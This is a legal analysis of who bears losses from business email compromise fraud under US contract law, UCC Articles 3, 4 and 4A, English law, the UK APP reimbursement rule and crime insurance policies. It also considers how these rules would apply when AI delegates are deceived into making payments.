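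Another dealer, Bill Estes Ford, was buying six Explorers when it received false wiring instructions on October 9. It became suspicious and contacted Beau Townsend. Columbro changed his password, but nobody looked at his mailbox settings until October 13. That day he called Colglazier to ask when the check would arrive. The hacker had already emptied the account. Don Hinds refused to return the cars, and Beau Townsend sued.

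### Is the price still owed?

Under ordinary contract law, a buyer who takes the goods owes the seller the price, and sending the money to a stranger does not pay the debt. In 2017 the district court applied this rule and ordered Don Hinds to pay the full price, because Beau Townsend had never received it. The court ruled this way although it found both companies negligent, the seller with its email security and the buyer in not confirming who had asked for a wire transfer. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Nigerians Phish a B2B Transaction & Steal $736k. Who Bears the Loss?*, raises the question of whether the seller should have confirmed payment before letting the cars go.

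In November 2018, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed this decision as too simple. Judge Siler suggested treating the case as a mutual mistake, since one side believed they had agreed on payment by check and the other on a wire transfer. A court can often cancel a contract based on a shared mistake, but returning the cars would not bring back Don Hinds's money, and the cars had lost value. The court would have to allocate the loss instead, and Siler concluded from earlier cases that it should fall on the party in the best position to prevent the fraud.

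Siler also considered agency law, which covers when one person's acts bind another. In an Ohio case from 1945, a company had closed its parking lot for the day but failed to secure it. A teenager posed as the attendant, took a customer's keys and crashed her car. The court held that the company could be liable if its carelessness had made the teenager look like its employee and the customer had taken reasonable care herself. By the same reasoning, a seller that left its mailbox unprotected might be liable for emails a hacker sent from it. Siler noted that later Ohio courts had not applied this idea consistently.

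Both approaches depend on who was careless, and the companies disagreed about that, and even about whether Columbro and Colglazier had agreed on a check by telephone. The district court had decided the case without a trial, which a court may do only if no important facts are in dispute, so the Sixth Circuit sent it back for a trial on fault. According to Troutman Pepper, a law firm, the two companies then settled, so no court decided who was in the better position.

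The ruling also left it unclear how a court should divide the loss. Siler wrote of finding the party in the best position to prevent the fraud, which suggests that one side bears the whole loss. But he also wrote of dividing the loss by comparative fault. If a trial had found Don Hinds 60 percent at fault, Don Hinds would have had to pay the full $736,225 again under the first test. Under the second, it would have owed a further $441,735, and Beau Townsend would have absorbed the rest.

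### A rule written for checks

The best-placed-party test comes from the imposter rule in the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales, checks and other business matters that US states have adopted with variations. Section 3-404 applies when a criminal obtains a check by posing as the person it is meant for. If a company writes a check to someone posing as its supplier and a bank pays it in good faith, the company normally bears the loss. The reason given in the official comment is that the company is in the best position to avoid the fraud. But if the bank's failure to take ordinary care contributed substantially to the loss, the company can recover a corresponding share from the bank.

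Under section 3-406, someone whose lack of ordinary care contributed substantially to a forged signature cannot raise the forgery against a person who paid the check in good faith. If that person was careless too, the two share the loss according to fault (Nebraska Legislature, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-406*). The comment to this section, available on the D.C. Council's site, gives the example of an employer who keeps blank checks and a rubber stamp of his signature in an unlocked drawer. A mailbox with a weak password is a fair modern equivalent.

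These sections mainly divide losses between check writers and banks, but courts have extended the imposter rule by analogy to cases where a seller is still waiting for a wire transfer. In *Peeples v. Carolina Container* (2021), a federal court in Georgia doubted that they should. It reasoned that a hacked email is not a negotiable instrument (a check or similar document), so applying the rule to one might amount to judges making law. It held the buyer liable under the contract, regardless of who had been careless. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Business Email Compromise Fraud* notes that neither side had asked for the imposter rule, so the court's remarks on it may not count as part of the decision.

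The Georgia court was right that the text does not cover wire transfers. But the idea that a careless party should bear a loss extends beyond checks, and Siler found versions of it in the law of mistake and of agency. A stronger objection is that the test makes the result harder to predict. A seller who relies on the contract only has to prove that the money never came, but a dispute over care may require a trial about passwords and email settings.

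### Who has lost under the test

Siler relied on two earlier cases with opposite results. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a buyer in Florida agreed to pay $570,000 for twelve trucks. It received the same wiring instructions as in past deals, then "updated" ones naming a different beneficiary and an out-of-state bank. Criminals had hacked both companies' email accounts, and the court found neither company negligent in maintaining them. But it held that the conflicting instructions should have prompted the buyer to call the seller, so the buyer bore the loss. The seller had not delivered the trucks and could keep them.

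In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), the party owed the money bore the loss. Bile had settled a discrimination claim for $63,000 and was due a check. His lawyer received an email in Bile's name asking for the money to go to an account in London, but called Bile and learned that the email was fake. The lawyer deleted it and did not warn the other side. Two days later, a hacker using the lawyer's own email address sent a similar request to the other side's law firm, which paid. The court found that the firm had taken ordinary care and that the lawyer's silence had contributed substantially to the loss, so Bile could not demand a second payment.

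The payer has usually lost since then. Masuda Funai's *Beware of Business E-mail Compromise ("BEC") Schemes* (2022) describes rulings against payers in Nevada and West Virginia in 2020 and concludes that courts now give less weight to whose email the criminals hacked first. In Alabama, a company sent a $50,000 settlement to an impostor after its lawyer and bookkeeper both failed to call to check the instructions. The appeals court accepted that the fraud would have been hard to detect but made the company pay again, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham.

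California's first appeal decision on the question, *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Development Corp.*, followed in May 2025. The defendants in an injury case had agreed to pay $475,000 by check to the trust account of the plaintiff's law firm. A week later, someone posing as that firm asked for a wire transfer to a different payee. According to Williams Mullen's *Email Payment Scams* (2025), the defendants' lawyers telephoned before paying, but they spoke to a "Head of Finance" named in the impostor's emails. They also knew that another number in the emails did not work. The plaintiff's side had received no false emails before the transfer, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, and the trial court found that it bore no fault. The appeals court upheld the order that the defendants pay the full $475,000.

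According to a summary by Proskauer, another law firm, the California court also listed the facts that judges have considered in such cases. These facts include how well each side protected its computers, whether either knew that criminals were targeting the payment and warned the other, whether anyone overlooked a false address, and whether the payer called to confirm the instructions.

Proving that a payer did not call is much easier than proving how a hacker got in. In *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (Bush, 2025), Smyrna, a concrete company, mailed two checks totaling about $267,700 to a false address for its business partner Schultz. Because these were checks, the imposter rule applied directly. Schultz used a Yahoo account with shared passwords, which the trial court considered commercially unreasonable. But criminals had sent emails from both companies'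 real addresses, and nobody could show whose system they had entered. Smyrna clearly had not called Schultz, although Schultz had called Smyrna about a similar email two months before the fraud on Smyrna began. The Sixth Circuit upheld a ruling that Smyrna bore the whole loss, and distinguished *Beau Townsend* because this case had already gone to trial.

Not every court has adopted the test. Vinson & Elkins' *Who's to Blame?* reports no clear consensus under Texas law.

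In most of these cases, contract law alone would probably have produced the same result, because a payer who sent money to a criminal still owed the debt. The imposter rule mainly helps a payer who can prove that the other side's carelessness contributed to the fraud, as in *Bile*. There may be more such payers than appear in the rulings, since a seller with a weak case has good reason to settle.

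### The same dispute between two AI delegates

Suppose the two dealers had used AI delegates. A hacker gets into the mailbox that the seller's delegate manages and sends wiring instructions, which the buyer's delegate follows without calling the seller to confirm them. Suppose also that a court treats each delegate's conduct as that of the dealer it acts for, though whether a court would do so is a separate question.

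Under contract law the buyer would have to pay again. Under the best-placed-party test it would probably bear most or all of the loss, because the method of payment had changed, the payee had an unfamiliar name, and nobody called to check. The buyer would have a stronger case if it could show that the seller's delegate knew of the danger. If Bill Estes Ford's warning had come before the transfers and the delegate had filed it without telling the other buyers, the case would resemble *Bile*. The delegate's records might show exactly when it read the warning. They could also show how the hacker got in, which nobody could prove in *Schultz*.

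The result could change if the buyer's delegate did call. Suppose it called the number on file, and the seller's delegate answered, found the false instructions in the hacked mailbox and confirmed them. The buyer would have taken the step that courts blamed other payers for omitting, and the seller's own delegate would have given the false assurance. A court applying the test would have good reason to put the loss on the seller. In *Thomas*, by contrast, the lawyers called someone the impostor had named.

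### What "ordinary care" would require of software

The UCC defines ordinary care for a business as "observance of reasonable commercial standards" that prevail in its area and line of business (quoted in UCC Made Easy, 2015). Nearly all the organizations in the AFP survey use callbacks, so a court could easily find that callbacks are the prevailing standard and that a buyer whose delegate skips them has failed to exercise ordinary care.

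What is reasonable also depends on how much effort a check takes, and software reduces that effort more for some checks than for others. A delegate can easily compare every instruction with the contract, the supplier record and earlier emails. In the Ford case, this would have revealed the switch from check to wire and the unfamiliar payee. The seller's delegate could have noticed that Colglazier had started writing from Gmail and that a new rule was deleting his emails. A court might therefore excuse a busy clerk for missing these signs but not a delegate, and the higher standard would apply to sellers as well as buyers.

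A callback still takes someone's time at the other company. Suppose each call costs $20 and the payment at stake is $100,000. If one in a thousand changes of bank account is fraudulent, the expected loss without a call is $100, so the call is worth making. If only one in a million routine payments to a known account is fraudulent, the expected loss is 10 cents and the call isn't worth making. Ordinary care for a delegate would then mean comparing every instruction with earlier ones and calling whenever the payee, account or method of payment changes.

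The UCC does not require a bank that processes checks automatically to examine each one, provided this follows the bank's own procedures and those do not differ unreasonably from general banking practice. A buyer might cite this rule to argue for a lower standard for its AI delegate, but the rule covers only banks. It also makes most sense where examining each item would be slow and expensive, whereas an AI delegate has to read the instruction anyway to pay.

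Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance that new bank details take effect only after a call to a named number. In *Thomas*, the written promise of a check made the request for a wire transfer look suspicious. Companies could also agree on who bears the loss if one side's delegate confirms a false account. In a similar case in the check rules, a thief gets into the computer that runs a company's check-writing machine. The company bears the loss if it had agreed that its bank could charge it for any check the machine produced, authorized or not.

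## Customer against bank: Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth and the British reimbursement rule

A buyer that has to pay its supplier twice may try to recover the first payment from a bank. For American businesses, the outcome depends mainly on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers wire transfers and ACH payments. (A separate federal law covers consumers' electronic payments.) Judge Wollman (2014), in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, explains that Article 4A dates from 1989, when businesses and banks were wiring more than a trillion dollars a day and no comprehensive law governed the transfers.

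### How Article 4A divides the loss

A customer that authorized a payment order bears the loss, even if it was tricked into doing so. Don Hinds Ford's office manager had the authority to send her three transfers and meant to send them, so the dealer's bank only did what its customer asked. Most BEC payments are authorized in this way, so victims have little claim against their own banks.

If a hacker sends the order with a stolen password, the customer has not authorized it, and the bank normally has to refund the money with interest. But the customer bears the loss after all if three conditions are met:

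1. The bank and the customer had agreed on a security procedure for checking that orders were genuine, and it was a commercially reasonable protection.
2. The bank accepted the order in good faith.
3. The bank followed the procedure, along with any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders it could accept.

The order then takes effect as the customer's own "whether or not authorized". The South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995) reproduces this wording with the official comments. According to those comments, a bank usually sees only a message on a screen and cannot tell who sent it, so it must rely on testing the message. Checks that the bank runs without the customer's agreement do not count as a security procedure, and neither does comparing signatures.

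The customer can also put the loss back on the bank by proving that nobody it had entrusted with payments caused the order, and that the criminal did not get his access or information from the customer. If a hacker steals a company's password despite excellent precautions, the company still bears the loss, because the password came from the company.

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable based on what the customer wanted, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. The procedure does not have to be the best available. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by payment orders that pass a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable.

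### The customer that declined dual approval

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held money for the parties to real estate sales in an account at BancorpSouth and wired it to the sellers at closing. The bank gave each user a password and used software called PassMark to recognize the user's computer, asking extra questions if someone logged in from an unfamiliar one. Customers could also set a daily limit on wires or require a second user to approve each wire with a separate password. Choice declined both and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk of letting one user act alone.

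In November 2009, a business partner warned Choice about criminals who infected computers, stole bank passwords and wired money abroad. Jim Payne of Choice forwarded the warning to the bank and asked whether it could limit foreign wires. The bank replied that it could not block only foreign wires, and again recommended dual approval. Payne declined because a colleague was often alone in the office, which would make two approvals difficult "unless we all shared pass words".

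A virus later gave a criminal an employee's password and let him imitate her computer, which got him past PassMark. On March 17, 2010, he wired $440,000 to Cyprus. Choice could not get the money back and sued the bank.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank in 2014. Judge Wollman accepted that a password and a recognized computer might no longer have been enough in 2010, when criminals could imitate both. But the bank had responded by offering Choice dual approval. With dual approval, the thief would have needed a second employee's credentials, and his payment order would have sat in a queue where staff could see it. The offer made the bank's procedures reasonable even though Choice had turned it down.

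Choice argued that its office was too small for dual approval. Wollman pointed out that the colleague in Payne's email had no authority to send wires. The two employees who did have that authority worked full time, and one could prepare a wire in the morning for the other to approve in the afternoon.

Choice also argued that someone at the bank should have looked at each payment for anything out of character. Wollman found no such requirement in Article 4A. BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking customers, and a bank executive testified that reviewing every wire would be impracticable.

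The good-faith requirement did not help Choice much either. It obliges a bank to apply its procedures as the customer could reasonably expect, but a court has little to examine if software does all the checking. The memo on the stolen wire read "invoice:equipment", although an escrow company has little use for equipment. Wollman thought this was too small a clue for employees whose only job was to route wires. He contrasted it with a Michigan case in which a bank had allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually held nothing.

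A bank can still lose in court if it fails to act on its own system's warnings. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank*, the bank's software flagged payments as unusually risky because of their timing, value and location. The bank let them through without telling the customer, which lost $345,444. The United States Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held in 2012 that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable.

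### A deceived delegate with the company's login

Suppose a company lets an AI delegate log in to its bank with the company's credentials and pay invoices of up to $20,000. Someone posing as a supplier persuades the delegate to send $18,000 to a new account. The company had allowed the delegate to pay invoices of that size, so a court would probably treat the payment as authorized, just as if a clerk had made it. The company would then bear the loss, and nobody would need to examine the security procedure.

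Suppose a false chief executive persuades the delegate to send $90,000. The company never allowed the payment, so it could argue that it had not authorized the order. But the delegate used the right credentials and passed the bank's checks. If those checks were reasonable and the bank had no sign of trouble, the order would still take effect.

The company might have a stronger argument under the exception for outsiders. The official comments assume that a criminal who gets past a security procedure needs confidential information, such as codes, from either the customer or the bank. Someone who deceives a delegate by email does not need the password. The current text in the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* refers to orders caused by a "person" whom the customer entrusted with payments or who gained access to the customer's systems. The company could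 argue that software is not a person and that the criminal gained no access.

The bank would reply that the employee who gave the delegate its login had indirectly caused the order, and that controlling the delegate amounts to access. The bank's reading better fits the purpose of the exception, which is to make the bank pay for leaks that do not come from the customer's side, but the company could still base an argument on the wording.

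A written restriction given to the bank would protect the company much more. The official comments list a maximum amount and a set of authorized payees as examples of limits a customer can impose. If the company gave the bank a $20,000 limit and the bank sent $90,000, the bank would have violated its customer's instruction. It could hardly claim to have believed that the delegate had authority for the larger amount, so it would have to refund the money. A limit that appears only in the delegate's instructions doesn't have this effect, because the bank has never seen it.

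Some banks can't apply every limit a customer wants, as Choice learned when it asked about limiting foreign wires. The court treated Payne's email as a question, not an instruction. A bank may also ignore an instruction that conflicts with its customer agreement or arrives too late to act on. So before giving a delegate access, a company should find out which limits its bank can enforce and put them in the agreement.

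The company should also keep the second approver's credentials away from the delegate. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, as revised in June 2026, the test is whether the bank met its obligations under the security procedure. If a delegate holds both passwords and enters both, the bank has received its two approvals and can say that it met those obligations. The company would have made the password-sharing mistake that Payne mentioned.

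*Choice Escrow* also suggests how the law could develop once banks offer separate logins for AI delegates, with lower limits and a fixed payee list. A company that refused such a login as inconvenient and signed a waiver would have trouble blaming the bank for a fraud the login would have stopped.

### The receiving bank that did not read its warnings

The company might instead sue the bank that received the money. Studco Building Systems, a metal fabricator in New York State, tried this in *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* after a fraud in October 2018 (Niemeyer and Wynn, 2025). Someone posing as an account manager at Olympic Steel, Studco's supplier for more than nine years, emailed Studco that Olympic had changed banks. The email came from "Olysteel.net" instead of "Olysteel.com", and the new account was at a local credit union in Newport News, Virginia,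 although Olympic was based in Ohio.

Studco did not call Olympic to check. It sent four ACH payments, totaling $558,868.71, that named "Olympic Steel Inc" as the recipient and used the account number in the email. The account belonged to Lesa Taylor, who had answered a job advertisement and apparently believed she was handling money for a real estate business.

The credit union, 1st Advantage, had software that compared the names and recorded a mismatch for each of the four payments. But the software recorded hundreds or thousands of mismatches a day, some as trivial as a missing initial, and did not alert anyone. Nobody read the reports until Studco's president told the credit union about the fraud on November 21. The trial judge found this commercially unreasonable and ordered 1st Advantage to repay Studco.

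In March 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision. Under section 4A-207, a receiving bank may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number identify different people. It has no duty to compare them, and it does not have actual knowledge merely because it could have read a warning. Studco had already paid Olympic a second time and bore the whole loss.

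The official commentary on the section justifies the rule by noting that the payer dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number. This is partly reasonable, since a call to Olympic could have prevented the fraud. Niemeyer and Wynn also had good reason to worry about the cost of checking every mismatch in a network that processes more than 33 billion transfers a year.

But the rule gives banks a reason not to read warnings about mismatched names. If an employee had read and understood the first warning, 1st Advantage could have been liable for the later payments, so the bank was safer leaving the reports unread. Software could easily distinguish a missing initial from a payment meant for a steel company arriving in a private person's account, so a bank could review the serious mismatches without stopping payments over harmless ones.

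If a bank used an AI agent to review them, a court would have to decide whether the bank knew what the agent had detected. The Fourth Circuit cited an earlier definition of actual knowledge as something a person has "subjectively recognized", which is hard to apply to software.

Under this section, the payer's position is the same whether a clerk or an AI delegate entered the account number. If a delegate takes the supplier's correct name from the company's records but copies the account number from a false invoice, the receiving bank may still pay by number alone. The appeals court said Studco might have had a claim against its own bank, but 1st Advantage owed it nothing.

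### Philipp v. Barclays

In English law, too, the first question is whether the customer gave the order. In 2018 a man who claimed to work for Britain's financial regulator convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they needed to move their savings to safe accounts. Mrs. Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice and ordered transfers of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed it. The couple had refused to cooperate with a police officer who warned them about the fraud. They tried to persuade the bank to send another £250,000 after it had frozen the account on a tip from the police.

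The couple lost £700,000, most of their life savings. Mrs. Philipp sued, arguing that Barclays should have held her payments because it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The UK Supreme Court rejected her argument in July 2023. Lord Leggatt (2023), in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, wrote that a bank has a strict duty to carry out a payment its customer has authorized, and that the wisdom of the payment is not the bank's concern. A customer who is deceived into authorizing a payment still intends to make it, so the duty applies. Leggatt left it to Parliament and regulators to decide whether banks should compensate such victims. The court let her pursue a smaller claim, that Barclays had waited about two months after she reported the fraud before trying to recall the money.

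Mrs. Philipp had relied on earlier cases in which a company's agent, such as a director, stole from the company by ordering payments. If a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect this, it must check with the company before paying. Leggatt explained that these cases are about authority. A company does not authorize its agent to steal from it, so the agent's order may not be the company's order. This reasoning did not apply to Mrs. Philipp because she had given her orders herself.

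A deceived delegate resembles Mrs. Philipp more than a thieving director, because it is trying to serve its principal. Leggatt also applied the bank's strict duty to orders from an agent with apparent authority, which is an agent the principal has made to look authorized. A company that gives a delegate its login would find it hard to deny that the delegate had apparent authority, even for a payment above a limit the company had not disclosed to the bank.

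According to Bergson (2026), in *Tacking fraud*, the bank must ask questions only if it has reason to doubt the agent's authority. Bergson was one of Barclays' barristers in *Philipp*, but the Court of Appeal took the same view in *Giwa v JNFX* (2025).

One part of Leggatt's reasoning fits an AI delegate less well. Mrs. Philipp argued that the size and destination of her payments should have alarmed the bank. Leggatt answered that she knew those facts herself and still wanted to pay. He suggested that a bank might have to alert its customer if it had important information the customer lacked, such as a police warning, but he did not settle the exact test.

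When a delegate makes a payment overnight, its principal may know neither the amount nor the payee, while the bank knows both. The principal could argue that the bank should have asked. The bank would reply that the principal had chosen to let the delegate know these things on its behalf. I would not expect a court to make banks wake principals over every large payment, but

 a bank that ignored a police warning about the receiving account would be in a much weaker position.

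A company can also change these rules by contract. Leggatt noted that a bank could expressly agree not to carry out orders it had reason to think resulted from deception. Article 4A lets a bank agree in writing to bear more of the risk of unauthorized orders. A bank would presumably want low limits or a fee in return.

### The British reimbursement rule

Two weeks before the court ruled, Parliament passed a law requiring the Payment Systems Regulator to make banks reimburse some victims of what Britain calls authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. The reimbursement rule took effect on October 7, 2024.

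The reimbursement rule protects consumers, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and "micro-enterprises", which have fewer than ten employees. Larger companies are not covered and remain subject to *Philipp*. The rule covers only payments between UK accounts over Faster Payments, the country's instant payment network, so it would not have covered the Philipps' transfers abroad. Banks do not have to reimburse victims who were grossly negligent, according to Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025), and ordinary disputes with a seller do not count as fraud.

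The maximum reimbursement is £85,000, though a bank may choose to pay more. It may also deduct an excess of up to £100. FF News reports that the sending and receiving banks share the cost equally. If a shopkeeper loses £20,000 to a false supplier, he should get back at least £19,900, with each bank paying about half. For a loss of £700,000 within the UK, the maximum would cover only about 12 percent.

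The receiving bank pays its half whether or not it knew anything was wrong. If this rule had applied to Studco's payments, 1st Advantage could not have defended itself by showing that it hadn't read the warnings. Unlike section 4A-207, the British rule therefore gives banks a financial reason to look for criminals' accounts among their own customers.

### Results after eighteen months

Banks returned £316 million to victims between October 2024 and March 2026, or 88 percent of the money lost in claims that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Consumers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks closed 82 percent of claims within five business days and rejected only 3 percent on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care.

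The average reimbursement was therefore about £1,050 per qualifying claim. This is a tiny fraction of the average BEC loss, so the British results are of little use for estimating the cost of covering companies.

Frontier Economics' evaluation of the policy, published in July 2026, estimated that it had reduced fraud losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* adds that the banks with the most fraud before the policy improved the most. Frontier put the reimbursement rate for qualifying claims at 97 percent. The regulator's figure of 88 percent is lower partly because it includes losses that banks need not cover, such as amounts above £85,000. Across all claims, including those outside the rule, the rate rose from 54 to 65 percent.

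The evaluation found no evidence for critics' prediction that people would become careless if banks covered their losses. The share of claims that banks rejected for lack of care has fallen, but this is weak evidence because the share also depends on how strict the banks are. Results still vary from bank to bank, and the regulator planned to consult on greater consistency before the end of 2026.

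### Whether the rule covers a deceived delegate

The regulator describes an APP scam as one in which a consumer "is deceived into sending a payment". If a fake supplier's message leads a shopkeeper's AI delegate to pay £20,000, the shopkeeper has not been deceived, because he never saw the message. A bank could reject his claim on that ground.

The shopkeeper can reply, with good reason, that the bank must accept the delegate's order as his to treat the payment as authorized. It would then be inconsistent for the bank to deny that the delegate was also acting for him when it was deceived. If the bank conceded that he had not authorized the payment, other British regulations would normally require a full refund by the end of the next business day, with no £85,000 cap. The bank would usually be better off accepting the claim as APP fraud and recovering half from the receiving bank.

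The bank might also argue that he was grossly negligent to give software unlimited access to his account. The low rejection rate is somewhat reassuring for him, but it reflects how banks judge mistakes people make themselves. His case would be stronger if he had set a payment limit and told the delegate to stop at any warning from the bank.

### The EU Payment Services Regulation

The European Union is moving toward a narrower refund rule. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that would require a bank to refund a consumer who pays a criminal posing as that bank, provided the consumer reports the fraud to the police. Banks without adequate fraud prevention would also have to cover customers' losses. The regulation gives banks a transition period, and these duties do not yet apply in late 2026.

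The refund for bank impersonation would not help a company whose delegate obeyed or paid an impostor posing as an executive or supplier. It could help a consumer whose delegate received a message, apparently from the bank, telling it to move his savings to a safe account. As in Britain, he would first have to show that deceiving his delegate counts as deceiving him. The duty to prevent fraud might be more useful to companies, but a company would have to show that the bank's safeguards were inadequate. If the payment was made with the right credentials from the usual system, those safeguards might have had little to detect.

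## Insurers and employees: Medidata v. Federal Insurance and Peebles Media v. Reilly

If neither the counterparty nor a bank has to cover the loss, the company that paid the criminal can still claim on its insurance or sue the employee who fell for the fraud. Many crime policies, which insure a company against theft, have a "computer fraud" clause that insurers wrote with hackers in mind. In BEC, the criminal uses a computer, but an employee decides to pay. US appeals courts have disagreed about whether that decision excludes the loss from coverage under the clause.

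### A false president at Medidata

Medidata, a software company, lost $4.8 million to criminals who wrote to its employees about an acquisition. An email that appeared to come from the company's president approved the wire transfer, according to Simpson Thacher's *Two Federal Circuit Courts Rule That Fraudulent Wire Transfer Losses Are Covered* (2018). The employees sent the money the same day.

Medidata's email ran on Google's servers, which compared each incoming address with the profiles of Medidata's staff. If the address matched, the system displayed the employee's full name and picture, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2017). The criminals had disguised their address as the president's, so Medidata's own system displayed the president's name and picture on their emails.

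Medidata's policy with Federal Insurance covered losses from the "entry of Data into" a computer system or a "change to Data elements or program logic". Federal Insurance argued that this wording covered only hacking, and Medidata admitted that it had not been hacked. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit still ruled for Medidata in *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018). It held that the clause applied because the code that disguised the sender had entered the email system and changed what it displayed.

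Federal also argued that the loss was not "direct" because employees had chosen to send the money. The court answered that New York law generally treats a direct loss as one with a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to be held legally responsible for it. The emails had set off a quick series of events, and the employees acted because they believed the president wanted them to. Federal had to pay $5.84 million, including interest. It asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused in August 2018, according to Hunton's *Second Circuit Stands By Medidata Spoofing Decision* (2018).

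The decision is not a binding precedent, and it depends heavily on the disguised address. A criminal who writes from a supplier's real, hacked mailbox does not need to disguise the address, so a victim with the same policy might not be covered.

### American Tooling and Apache

A week later, another appeals court ruled for American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer deceived by a criminal posing as its Chinese supplier. The company had emailed the supplier to ask for its outstanding invoices. The criminal intercepted the email and replied as the supplier, using an audit as the reason to ask for payment to a new account. He later claimed that "new bank rules in the province" had blocked the payment, promised to return it and asked for another. The company had no procedure for confirming new bank details and lost $834,107.76.

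American Tooling Center's policy covered a direct loss "directly caused by" computer fraud, defined as using any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer of money. The insurer, Travelers, argued that the company had suffered no direct loss because it already owed the supplier that money. Moore (2018), in *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, rejected this argument, reasoning that a thief who snatches a banknote from someone about to repay a debt has still robbed that person. She also refused to limit the clause to hacking, since Travelers could have written that limit into the policy. The D&O Diary's *6th Circ. Crime Policy's Computer Fraud Section Covers Email Scheme Losses* (2018) describes the ruling as potentially more useful to policyholders than *Medidata* because it relies less on how the criminal manipulated the email system.

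Two years earlier, the oil company Apache had lost a similar case. In 2013 a caller posing as its supplier Petrofac asked an Apache employee in Scotland to change Petrofac's bank details. The employee said the request had to be on Petrofac's letterhead. A week later the criminals emailed a forged letter from "petrofacltd.com", which imitated the real domain, "petrofac.com". An Apache employee called the number on the letter and was told the request was genuine, and a colleague then approved the change. Apache paid £4.3 million into the criminals' account. It recovered much of the money but claimed a loss of about £1.5 million.

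Apache's policy used nearly the same words as American Tooling's, covering losses "resulting directly from" the use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit called the email "merely incidental" in *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Co.* (2016). The judges blamed the loss on Apache's failure to investigate properly, and pointed out that Apache had asked for the letter. They feared that covering every fraud that involves an email would turn computer fraud insurance into general fraud insurance.

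The two courts mainly disagreed about the steps between the email and the payment. American Tooling's staff had confirmed that the supplier had done the work, then selected the invoice, typed in the account number and had a second employee approve the wire. Moore regarded these steps as a result of the deception. The Fifth Circuit regarded similar steps at Apache as separate causes of the payment. It also applied Texas law, which favors reading identical policy terms the same way everywhere. It found no surviving decision from another court that extended coverage to a fraud conducted only by email.

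Moore's reading fits the words better, because an insurer that writes "any computer" can expect customers to take it literally. The Fifth Circuit's approach also has an awkward result, since Apache made a call, though to the wrong number, and recovered nothing, while American Tooling won without having any verification procedure.

### The same clauses with a delegate

When an AI delegate pays on its own, no employee's decision comes between the false email and the payment. This should make it easier to argue that the computer caused the loss directly. If an employee approves each payment, the insurer can still rely on *Apache*.

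The wording in *Medidata* could cause more trouble. Federal had relied on an earlier New York case, *Universal American*, in which criminals submitted claims for medical services that nobody had provided. The policy in that case did not cover the loss, because the criminals had lied in the claims without interfering with the computer system. A false invoice uploaded to the portal where a delegate normally collects invoices looks much the same. Prompt injection is closer to tampering, since the text changes how the software behaves, although an insurer could reply that it changes neither the model nor its code.

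A loss can be indirect even when the criminal deceived a machine. Moore discusses another 2018 case, in which criminals manipulated a company's computer system to redeem the value of prepaid debit cards twice. The company transferred money to an account at another firm, but could still freeze that money until the criminals had used the cards and the firm had deducted their purchases. The Eleventh Circuit found too many steps between the manipulation and the loss. A court could reach the same result if a deceived delegate moved money into a wallet the company still controlled and a criminal later took it.

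### Social engineering cover

Insurers responded to these disputes by selling separate cover for "social engineering", meaning frauds that work by deceiving people. Such additions to crime policies were already widespread when the court decided *Apache*, according to Mondaq's *Apache Corporation*. They avoid much of the argument over what the computer did, but usually pay far less.

In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis Insurance*, decided by the Fifth Circuit in 2021, a company had sent just over $1 million to a fraudster posing as a supplier. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud but only $100,000 for social engineering. The larger cover applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent, and its employees had knowingly made these, so the company received $100,000.

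Many insurers also refuse to pay for social engineering losses unless the company first confirmed the request by callback verification. Apache's call would not have met this condition, because the number came from the criminals' letter. A company whose delegate makes these calls should keep the telephone records to show the insurer. It should also check that the policy allows software to make the calls, because a clause may require an employee to do so.

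### Is a delegate an "employee"?

The social engineering clause in *Mississippi Silicon* covered an employee acting in "good faith reliance" on an instruction that falsely appeared to come from a client, vendor or another employee. Crime policies commonly define an employee as a natural person whom the company pays and directs. An AI delegate is not a natural person, so if it pays a fake supplier by itself, the insurer can reject the claim however convincing the deception was.

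Courts interpret ambiguous policy terms in the customer's favor, but "natural person" is hardly ambiguous. The company would do better to show that an employee also relied on the false instruction. The claim is fairly strong if a clerk approved the payment after reading the delegate's summary of the supplier's email. It is weaker if the clerk only set up the delegate six months earlier, because he relied on the delegate and never saw the instruction.

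"Good faith" is also hard to apply to a delegate because it normally describes an honest state of mind. The delegate's records could show that it treated the supplier as genuine and had no sign of fraud, which may be as close to good faith as software can come. But they could also show that it noted a suspicious address and paid anyway, whereas a clerk who did the same might deny having noticed the address.

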